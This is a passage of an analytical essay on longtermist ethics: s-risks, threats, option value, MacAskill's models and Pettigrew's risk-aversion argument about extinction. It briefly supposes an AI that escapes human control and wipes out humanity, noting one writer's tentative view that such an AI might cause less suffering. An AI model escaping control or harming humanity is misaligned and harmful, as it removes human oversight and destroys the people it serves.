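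The best hedonistic future could still be hard to find. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who both want to maximise happiness may disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. But anyone trying to maximise suffering would face the same questions about suffering. Under hedonism, then, both extremes are hard to reach, which leaves only DiGiovanni's claim that suffering arises more readily than happiness when nobody is aiming at either.

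### Routes to astronomical suffering

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. A future could contain that much suffering without being anti-eutopia, and might even contain more happiness than suffering, so s-risks are relevant to the middle futures too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some other large-scale goal; agential s-risks, which involve intentional harm; and natural s-risks, which arise without anyone's intervention.

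Digital workers are the usual example of an incidental s-risk. People might create huge numbers of artificial minds to do useful work, and those minds might suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that self-interest could lead people to create digital servants with bad lives. As with factory farming, this could happen even though few people are malicious. DiGiovanni adds that artificial minds would be even stranger to us than animals. He also argues that someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to stop people from causing more suffering would have been badly wrong.

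The other half of the motivational asymmetry, that some people want to do good for its own sake, helps more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if improving digital workers' lives is cheap, a minority who care could pay the indifferent majority to do it. This works only if that minority has something to bargain with and most of the suffering is cheap to remove.

The asymmetry addresses deliberate cruelty most directly, but the relevant question here is how common cruel motives are among people who hold power. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in powerful individuals make these risks worse, and gives Hitler and Stalin as examples. As an illustration, if one person in 1,000 has extreme sadistic traits but such people are 20 times as likely as others to become dictators, about 2% of dictators will have them. That 2% would matter a great deal if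 a ruler's power could last for millions of years, regardless of what everyone else wanted.

Threats are a harder problem for MacAskill, because they can lead someone to cause suffering deliberately without valuing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat so that people will believe her next time.

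Alice fits MacAskill's account of motives, since she harms the animals only as a means to something else. But unlike a tyrant who only wants to stay in power, she has a reason to choose whatever Bob would find worst. Her threat also works only because Bob is altruistic. More altruism could therefore give people like Alice more to exploit, so the motivational asymmetry does not make suffering from such threats less likely and might make it more likely.

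MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what happens if people spend 1% of all resources carrying out the worst possible threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its potential value. It loses one point because those resources produce nothing good and one because they produce something bad. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is certainly negative. With a weight of 10, the top of MacAskill's range, the future keeps 89% of its potential value.

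That calculation assumes that the other 99% of resources do as much good as they could. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that a future in which humanity survives would on average achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the other resources did only a tenth of the good they could, they would contribute 0.099, while the 1% used to carry out threats would subtract 0.1 at a weight of 10. The value of the future would then be slightly below zero.

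Threats can do damage even when nobody carries them out. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would be stable. They conclude that threats could make some futures built on compromise worse than extinction, and that preventing them is worth considerable sacrifice. But they have not studied the problem in depth, and there is little public research on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

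80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction, but adds that so few people study them that it is hard to know. A low probability is reassuring only if k, the ratio of anti-eutopia's badness to eutopia's goodness, is not too high. If k is 50, a 1 in 500 chance of anti-eutopia would cancel the expected value of a 10% chance of eutopia.

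## Models of the value of preventing extinction

If MacAskill's argument succeeds, human survival has positive expected value. It doesn't follow that preventing extinction is worth a lot, or that it should come before other ways of improving the future. On a scale where eutopia is +1, an expected future value of +0.05 or +0.9 would fit his conclusion, but preventing extinction would be worth 18 times as much in the second case.

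The sign can also change once one considers what would happen without humanity, and what else the work would achieve. The value of a project that lowers the risk of extinction is roughly

(reduction in risk) × (value of survival − value of extinction) + side effects

Chapter 9's argument concerns only the value of survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider the other terms, which they think give even pessimists some reason to want humanity to survive.

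### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who is unsure whether the future will be good might want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide. If they found that settling space would do more harm than good, they could decide against it, whereas extinction would take that choice away. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value. MacAskill appealed to it in 2014, when he wrote that humanity can always let itself go extinct later.

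Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the benefit is real but small. In their model, it is 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. For comparison, if the possible values of the future follow a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who always chose correctly would add about 0.22.

To make good use of the option not to settle space, people would have to understand what settlement would lead to, care enough to give up large profits, and coordinate well enough that no group settled space on its own. People like that would probably settle space fairly well, so most of them would not need the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the disvalue in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not refrain from settling space.

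They illustrate this with made-up numbers for the value of settling space:

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the expected value is −3.75. Good agents who knew that the suffering-focused view was right would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the expected value to −1.25. If indifferent agents also stayed at home, the expected value would be +25. Good agents' option to stay at home therefore provides less than a tenth of the possible gain.

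*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the option is itself dangerous, because a small group with the power to end humanity might use that power even when the future looks excellent.

The option's value depends on why someone is uncertain. Someone who can't decide between moral views but trusts later generations to reflect carefully has a good reason to leave the decision to them, while someone who fears that later generations won't be altruistic has almost none. DiGiovanni is closer to the second position. He expects the evolved bias in favour of life to persist in any surviving civilisation, and he thinks that people who came to regret settling space would have little power to stop it.

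### What would come after humanity

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or aliens could settle the region of space that humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a civilisation to be worse than ours by our own standards, because what we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and brains.

The possibility that another civilisation would replace us matters most to pessimists. Suppose that human settlement of space would be bad, and that if we went extinct, another civilisation would replace us with probability p and be x times as bad. Extinction then has an expected badness of p × x, compared with 1 for survival. DiGiovanni notes that a pessimist should therefore favour survival only if x is greater than 1/p.

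The replacement has to be more than twice as bad as humanity if p is 0.5, and more than ten times as bad if p is 0.1. DiGiovanni reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is 30%, which requires a factor above 3.3. He adds that the true threshold is somewhat higher, because a civilisation that starts millions or billions of years later can reach less of space. If it reached only half as much, it would have to be more than four times as bad per unit of space at p = 0.5.

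Brauner and Grosse-Holz's derivation limits how large x can be. They assume that the replacement would have a worse ratio of good to bad than humanity, but also less good and bad in total, because most of its aims would be neutral to us. A pessimist might expect human settlement to produce 40 units of good and 60 of bad, a net −20. Under these assumptions, the replacement could be no worse than −100, or five times as bad. Survival could then be the lesser evil at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.1. For someone who expects 10 units of good and 90 of bad, the replacement could be at most 1.25 times as bad, so survival could be the lesser evil only if p were above 0.8. The possibility of replacement makes extinction look worse to every pessimist, but it changes the conclusion mainly for mild ones.

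Optimists could place more value on preventing human extinction if humanity's replacement would be bad, or less if it would be fairly good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that someone divided equally between optimism and pessimism should become more favourable to preventing extinction.

Nobody has much evidence about x, since humanity is the only civilisation anyone has observed. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms. An AI that escaped human control and wiped out humanity would be a special case, because it would probably settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values would be better on almost any moral view. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks such an AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

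### Rescuing beings elsewhere

The universe may already contain suffering that only a spacefaring civilisation could relieve. For a pessimist, relieving it is one of the few ways human expansion could do a great deal of good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate its importance from a point of view that counts only suffering and other bads. They put the probability that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about at 20%, and assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad in it. They combine this with their guess that altruistic aims will get 40 times the resources of anti-altruistic ones. The calculation, as a share of all the resources in those two groups, is

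- bads created: 1/40 = 2.5%
- bads relieved: 20% × 25% × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5%

Humanity would then relieve about twice as much as it created.

DiGiovanni accepts everything except the ratio of 40 to 1, and thinks 10 to 1 is the most one could justify. He argues that the values that spread most successfully will probably favour creating more life, so people who set out to help beings elsewhere might increase the number of those beings, and with it the amount of extreme suffering. At 10 to 1, humanity creates 10% and relieves 4.5%, so the conclusion reverses. The two sides balance at about 21 to 1, and nobody can estimate the ratio precisely enough to say whether it is higher or lower than that.

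Even the ratio of 40 to 1 is too favorable to the rescuers, because it counts only the bad things people create on purpose and leaves out suffering that arises as a side effect, as on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their result an upper bound, since altruists might run out of existing suffering to relieve.

### Other effects of the same work

A large epidemic or a nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Work to prevent extinction therefore often prevents smaller catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values or push them into an arms race over dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these smaller catastrophes is about half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction. They add that much of the work to prevent extinction promotes international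 cooperation, which makes many other bad outcomes less likely.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's best argument for pessimists is probably that work to prevent extinction also promotes cooperation, because this does not depend on guesses about aliens. But DiGiovanni replies that anyone who mainly wants more cooperation should promote it directly. Work to prevent extinction could be good overall and still be a poor choice compared with the alternatives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that targeted work on extinction would look roughly neutral to the most sceptical pessimist.

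### MacAskill's later model

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares preventing extinction with improving the futures in which humanity survives. He models the future's expected value as the probability of survival times the average value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future's value. He also counts catastrophes such as an AI takeover that permanently disempowers humanity as non-survival, and treats them, like extinction, as worth roughly zero.

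His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and an average value of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of what is feasible. There are two ways to raise it:

- Eliminating the risk of extinction makes survival 20 percentage points more likely, for a gain of 20% × 10% = 2%.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 90 percentage points of value in 80% of cases, for a gain of 80% × 90% = 72%.

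The potential gain from improving the future is 36 times as large as the gain from removing all the risk of extinction. Raising the average value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing that risk.

| Probability of survival | Average value given survival | Ratio of potential gains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill adds a point he credits to the economist Philip Trammell. A world that only just avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so the futures people save may be worse than average. This makes preventing extinction less valuable than the simple multiplication implies.

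These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Suppose a certain amount of money could remove 1% of the risk of extinction. In the 80% and 10% case, the same money would do equal good if it closed about 0.03% of the gap between the average surviving future and the best one. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that people may be unable to close even a little of that gap, so he claims only that preventing extinction and improving surviving futures are of roughly similar priority.

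### Why the average might be so low

MacAskill expects the future to achieve little of its possible value because eutopia is a narrow target and future people are unlikely to aim at it accurately. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew may land on a large island by luck but needs good navigation to reach a small one.

To show how few futures may come close to the best possible one, "No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. Even this future could miss most of the possible value. On the total view, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times better than a civilisation confined to the solar system. The inhabitants might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, or might own digital minds that deserve rights.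 Some of these mistakes would be hard to notice, since everyone whose opinion counted could be content.

People could still reach a narrow target if most of them came to hold the right moral view and acted on it, or if a minority with that view traded with everyone else. MacAskill doubts that either will achieve most of the possible value. This weakens the account in *What We Owe the Future* of how long deliberation could lead to eutopia.

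The essays are consistent with the book's conclusion. A future that achieves 10% of its potential is better than nothing, and MacAskill already thought in 2022 that humanity might waste most of what it could achieve. But he now combines optimism about the sign of the future's value with considerable pessimism about its size. The model also assumes that survival is worth more than zero on average.

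A critic of the essays objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse's model leaves out futures that are worse than worthless, because it calculates value by multiplying factors between 0 and 1. Yet people might spread wild animals through space or mistreat digital minds, and a civilisation that became more powerful without becoming wiser could do more harm. If 99 in 100 surviving futures were worth an average of 10% of the best feasible future, and the remaining one were ten times as bad as the best is good, the overall average would be about zero.

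MacAskill says the series is mostly about making good futures better. He takes s-risks seriously, but suspects that aiming for very good futures is usually a higher priority, partly because he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

Including negative futures would strengthen MacAskill's case for improving the future. If survival were worth −5% on average, eliminating extinction risk would lose 1% instead of gaining 2%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 84%. Someone can therefore accept that improving the future has more potential than preventing extinction without accepting the motivational asymmetry.

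The same critic doubts that anyone can predict the effects of present efforts. A space treaty signed now might prevent a better one later, and making an event's effects last longer does not make them good. The product model is very sensitive to the number of factors. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, five factors give an average value of about 3%, and 100 factors give about 10⁻³⁰. With that many factors, preventing extinction would hardly matter compared with improving the future. This seems a better reason to distrust the model than to stop trying to prevent extinction.

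### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, five months before MacAskill published the essays, the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The forum asked users whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. According to *Announcing*, the forum's notice of the event, users could mark their position on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain why.

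The votes are hard to interpret because people answered different questions. The statement defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. In the event's *Discussion Thread*, one voter said they ignored this definition because it changed the statement's ordinary meaning so much.

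Voters also reached similar answers for different reasons. Some preferred improving the future because they thought it would be bad by default, others because so few people work on improving it. Several who favoured preventing extinction thought that improving the future would be more valuable but much harder. One said that extinction is among the very few events whose effects will predictably last. The poll is weak evidence about the future's value because it records the beliefs of a self-selected group of interested people, who cannot observe the future.

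### Risk aversion

Everything so far assumes that one should maximise expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a moderately cautious person could accept that the future is good in expectation and still prefer a higher chance of extinction.

His model has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life, and a "long" future has 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years.

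| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In this model, the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one and exactly as good as the miserable one is bad, so the badness ratio k is 1. Both assumptions favour MacAskill. If the probability of extinction falls by 1 in 100,000 and the probabilities of the other futures rise proportionally to make up the difference, expected value increases by about a billion units.

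Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. He introduces it with a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but choosing the certain 49 seems perfectly rational. Under Buchak's rule, the weight of an outcome is

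R(chance of something at least this good) − R(chance of something better)

where R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(q) = q, the rule is the same as expected value. Pettigrew's moderately risk-averse person has roughly R(q) = q^1.5, and would value the birdwatcher's gamble at about 35 species.

For this person, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so survival is a bad gamble and making extinction more likely is an improvement.

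The result holds for any initial probability of extinction. At this level of risk aversion, however, it reverses if art, knowledge and other goods make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses fairly quickly if the money spent on preventing extinction makes good futures more likely relative to bad ones. Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion and is agnostic about how to respond to it. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it.

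He also argues that people who are not risk-averse themselves should act as if they were. It seems wrong for a mountaineer leading a roped group to gamble with the safety of its cautious members, and future generations will presumably include many cautious people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to impose serious risks without consent explains the climbing case better. They add that our choices affect who will exist and therefore how cautious those people will be. In one of their examples, parents could have a child now who would grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child who would grow up to like risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would have favoured having the other.

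These replies do not answer someone who is risk-averse on their own account, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a better reply. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a long miserable future to a mediocre or happy one than to shift the same amount to extinction. A cautious person should therefore first consider working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Realistic attempts to hasten extinction would also involve violence and conflict, which could make a miserable future more likely.

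Their reply defeats the argument for hastening extinction, but it doesn't restore the priority of preventing extinction. A risk-averse person who accepts everything they say still has more reason to improve the future than to lengthen it.

### Why pessimists do not favour extinction

DiGiovanni doubts that preventing extinction is good, but strongly opposes trying to cause it. Violent or disruptive acts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. They would also override what almost everyone else wants, even though people with different values can achieve more by cooperating. An attempt that failed to kill everyone might leave a damaged, hostile world more likely to produce terrible suffering later. He also thinks that someone uncertain about ethics should be very reluctant to act so drastically against common sense.

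Other pessimists whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote reach similar practical conclusions. The philosopher David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the suffering of wild animals, and sees no ethical value in contemplating the destruction of civilisation. Tomasik does not support work on extinction risks other than those from AI, and advises people who share his priorities to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering. Lukas Gloor, another suffering-focused writer, thinks most work on extinction is unpromising for people with these values, except work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

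DiGiovanni recommends reducing s-risks and improving the long-run direction of civilisation. People who expect a good future can support much of this too, since they also want to avoid the worst outcomes.
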